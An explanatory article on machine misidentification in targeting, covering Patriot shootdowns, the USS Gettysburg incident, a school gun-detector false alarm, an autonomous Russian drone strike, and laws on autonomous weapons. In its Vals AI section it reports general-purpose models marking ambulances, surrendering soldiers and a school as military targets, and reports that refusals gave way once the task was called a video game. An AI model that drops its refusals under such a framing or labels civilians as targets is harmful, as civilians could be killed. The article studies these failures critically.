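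A crash rate can also miss a fault until that fault causes a serious crash. None of the Austin bus violations involved a collision, so they add nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Uber's record before the Tempe crash did not reveal that its software discarded a pedestrian's movements. In the preceding 18 months, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in two, according to the NTSB.

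Koopman recounts that after the dragging, Cruise's chief executive called it an extremely rare event and used the company's overall record to justify keeping its cars on the road. It was rare, but the recall covered 950 cars with the same defect, and any of them could have responded the same way to a person lying in front of it.

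## What happens when a machine mistakes friend for foe?

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object or person is friendly, hostile or neutral. A driverless car doesn't need to do this because it should avoid hitting anyone, but an air-defence battery has to destroy some of the aircraft it tracks and spare the others. Recognising an aircraft's type isn't enough to tell which side it belongs to. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both fly Su-27 fighters.

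### Coded replies and appearances

To avoid mistaking a friend for a foe, a ship or ground station can send an aircraft an encrypted radio challenge. A transponder on a friendly aircraft works out the right answer and transmits it. Engineers call this identification friend or foe (IFF), although it can only identify friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, but it may also be an airliner, which doesn't carry the military codes, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. The aircraft's wing may also be blocking the antenna during a turn, or the equipment that sent the challenge may be faulty.

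Suppose hostile aircraft never answer identification queries, friendly ones fail to answer 2% of the time, and there are 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile one. Then there will be 80 silent friendly aircraft for every silent hostile one. A silent aircraft is about 50 times as likely to be hostile as one picked at random, but the chance is still only 1 in 81.

The alternative is to judge by appearance or behaviour. Aircraft differ in shape, radio emissions and the pattern their engines add to a radar echo. Their speed, height and heading also help identify them, as does whether they keep to an agreed route. But a damaged friendly bomber taking the shortest way home may behave much like an attacker.

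Both methods failed over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters intercepted two American Black Hawk helicopters. The helicopters were using the wrong code for the area, and the fighters got no reliable friendly reply. The pilots flew past for a closer look, mistook the helicopters for Soviet-built Hinds and shot them down, killing 26 people.

### When enemies are rare

Suppose 1 object in 100 is hostile, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about hostile objects and 95% of the time about all the others. Out of 10,000 objects, it produces these results:

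| | Flagged as hostile | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged objects are hostile, or 16%:

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.16$$

To make nine in ten flags correct while still catching 95% of the hostile objects, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

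If a second sensor with the same accuracy also flagged the object, the 16% would rise to 78%, provided the two sensors err independently. A person who checks the first sensor's display does not count as a second sensor, because any error in the display will mislead the person too.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three people on board.

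The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British inquiry, whose summary came out in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software relied on flight path, with criteria broad enough to cover missiles from around the world. The criteria could have been much narrower if they had covered only the missiles Iraq had.

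The battery challenged the Tornado and received no reply, probably because a power fault had disabled the transponder without warning the pilot. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of challenge. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace.

Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. A human made the final decision, but had almost no other information to check the software against.

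Two days later, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and damaged it with a missile. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the Patriot launchers on standby, but on 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The US investigation found that the battery's crew had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready when a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

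In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force reported that Patriot batteries had engaged nine real ballistic missiles, and probably destroyed them all, in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only about 1 in 20,000 of the coalition flights, but 18% of the eleven real targets the batteries engaged.

The task force found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for a sky full of friendly planes. It called for more control by the operators, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

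Similar problems arose in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, part of a group that had been defending itself against Houthi missiles and drones, mistook two US Navy jets for anti-ship missiles. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, criticised the captain's decision to fire and his grasp of the situation. It also described faults in the ship's identification and data-sharing systems, and insufficient training with the rest of the group.

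### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Civilian threat-detection systems face even lower base rates of real threats. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil who was sitting outside after football practice and had been holding an empty crisp packet. Police officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched him.

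The district's security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the false alert, but the principal didn't know this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police. Omnilert, which makes the detector, said the system had worked as intended because its purpose was to send possible threats to people for rapid checking.

That defence is reasonable for the detector alone. If one camera view in a million contains a gun, a detector that wrongly flags only one in 100,000 will produce about ten false alarms for every real gun. A school that buys such a system should expect most alerts to be false and plan its response accordingly.

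### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit an apartment building in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

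Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises the newspaper's investigation. Operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two contained unencrypted Nvidia minicomputers, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code specifying what to attack. The target was most likely the station's propane tanks.

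In the more common arrangement, which soldiers call last-mile autonomy, an operator picks a target and the software handles only the final seconds of the attack. Both armies use this routinely because the drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the Zaporizhzhia drones at the end, but an operator could have picked a specific tank before launch. The code is stronger evidence that the software selected the target, because it listed types of object to attack.

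This evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

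The Zaporizhzhia strike may not have involved misidentification. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear the building on its way to the petrol station. Its software may well have recognised the propane tanks correctly, but recognising a tank doesn't involve estimating who is nearby, or what will happen to them if the drone hits something else on the way.

### Asking general-purpose models to find targets

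In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI published a test of whether general-purpose models can distinguish military targets from civilians. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, tested 14 models. They built a virtual battlefield set in eastern Ukraine and took nearly 200 views of it from three kinds of drone. They used an image model to make the scenes look more realistic, and also used real drone footage from the war.

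The models had to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medical staff in some scenes and 14 civilians in one. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. Albeu adds that models failed to treat journalists in visible press vests as protected. These are individual examples, and we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many civilians the models correctly left unmarked.

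The other main test used real satellite photographs of Minab in southern Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military compound. A wall has separated the two for years, and one of the photographs shows children in a playground. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 trials. NDTV reports that this was double the rate of any other company's model.

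OpenAI's three models never marked the school when the researchers asked plainly, but marked it in 28%, 41% and 34% of trials when the researchers described the task as a video game. At least two of the models had also marked very little in the drone scenes until they were told it was a game. The models' perfect score with the plain request may therefore partly reflect refusals to do the task rather than an ability to recognise a school.

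All 32 trials concerned the same building, so the result doesn't give a general rate for schools. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the test assessed image recognition rather than performance in any real military operation. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* adds that the test covered commercial models, and that delays and limited computing power on drones make such models hard to use for live targeting. Vals saw a more immediate risk that someone would use the models to label large amounts of combat video. The labeled video could then train a faster targeting system, which might learn the same mistakes.

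### What went wrong in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck the school that was later used as a test, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to outdated intelligence.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes two main failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's systems were not connected to one another. Of the seven requirements, the one that failed was state tracking, because the analyst's crucial observation was never added to the record on which the attack depended.

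The role of AI in the strike is disputed. The Decoder reports that Claude was part of Palantir's Maven targeting system, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Albeu, Bloomberg reported that overreliance on Maven contributed to the strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* reports that the internal US investigation denied that the technology had caused the error. The Vals test can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show how anyone chose the real target.

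Even if AI didn't choose the school, faster target selection leaves less time to find this sort of mistake. One analyst spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need 83 hours, and five minutes may not be enough to find an old note in a separate system.

### Would better perception solve the problem?

Better perception would prevent some of these mistakes. A more accurate classifier wouldn't confuse a crisp packet with a gun, or a Tornado with a missile. Keeping track of events would also help. A system that watched a soldier drop his rifle a minute ago has better evidence that he is surrendering than one that only sees him now, with his hands up.

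Even a perfect picture may not show whether someone is a fighter. A man carrying a rifle near a village may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals, and he could look the same in both cases. Under international humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. A soldier gains protection by clearly showing that he intends to surrender, or by being too badly wounded to fight. The weapon therefore needs to track changes in a person's status as well as identify the person.

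Surrender also requires someone to accept it, so recognising a soldier's raised hands won't save him if the drone has no way to accept his surrender. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, on the battlefield until he surrendered.

Even after identifying a lawful target, an attacker must avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Whether the harm is disproportionate depends on the target's military value, which may rest on plans that the weapon's sensors can't detect.

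People in war also try to deceive sensors, which pedestrians seldom do. Armies have long used decoys and camouflage, and Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If a weapon reliably spared anyone with raised hands or a press vest, some fighters would be tempted to exploit that, even though pretending to surrender or to be a civilian in order to attack is a war crime. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy against people who know how it works.

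Accurate identification can also help someone who wants to kill civilians. In 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to attack civilians in Kherson. The operators often saw the people they were attacking clearly on live video, and a better camera would have made those attacks easier. Anthropic has reported people misusing AI models for surveillance and for developing conventional weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get.

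### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

People make terrible mistakes in war, so machines should be judged by whether they would make fewer. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American battle deaths. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers because they don't get frightened or angry and don't need to protect themselves. Suppose killing an innocent person is nine times as bad as letting an attacker escape. Shooting is then justified only if the person is more than 90% likely to be hostile. A soldier who expects to die if he holds his fire may treat the two errors as equally bad, which lowers the threshold to 50%. An expendable robot could wait for better evidence. But this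 advantage shrinks when the machine is protecting people, as an air-defence battery does, because waiting puts them at risk.

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. During a gunfight with Iranian boats, crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Navy investigators thought that stress and expectation had probably distorted how the crew interpreted the data. The accuracy of the Aegis data doesn't prove that an automatic system would have held its fire, since it would still have had to judge from those data whether the aircraft was hostile.

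Supporters also point to tools meant to prevent attacks on civilians. The Belfer Center describes systems that pause an attack if they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports on a Palantir demonstration of software that combines data from several sources to check whether civilians are in or near a building. Such a tool might have helped in Minab if it had had access to the analyst's note. These descriptions show how AI could reduce harm, but don't measure whether it has done so in combat.

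In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Many autonomous systems are defensive, including some that protect ships from incoming missiles. Identifying a missile is much easier than identifying a combatant in a town, because a small object flying at a ship at high speed is rarely a civilian. Patriot did well against missiles but badly at identifying friendly aircraft in the same airspace.

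The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that whether human control makes a weapon safer is an empirical question, and that the answer varies by case. In The Daily Iowan's *UI professor's paper investigates AI use in military* (2025), she gives the example of a ship facing 300 drones, where nobody could approve each shot in time. She prefers to require human judgement throughout a weapon's life, including its design, testing and use.

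To answer her question, researchers would need to test soldiers and machines on the same realistic scenes, under the same time pressure, and count both the civilians attacked and the attackers missed. The scenes would need to include surrendering soldiers and people trying to deceive the system. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that militaries are adopting language models for targeting much faster than anyone can test them for real-world use. Even a good average result wouldn't be enough, because a software fault can be present in every copy of a weapon, as one was in Cruise's cars, whereas one frightened soldier's mistake affects one unit.

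### What the rules require

US Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

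No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although existing humanitarian law applies to them. In November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, and "develop" replaced "negotiate" in the text after some delegations objected.

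*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The organization wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such rules may be hard to enforce because a drone that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that follows an operator's choice. Hindustan Times points out that inspectors would probably have to recover the software from the wreckage to tell them apart.
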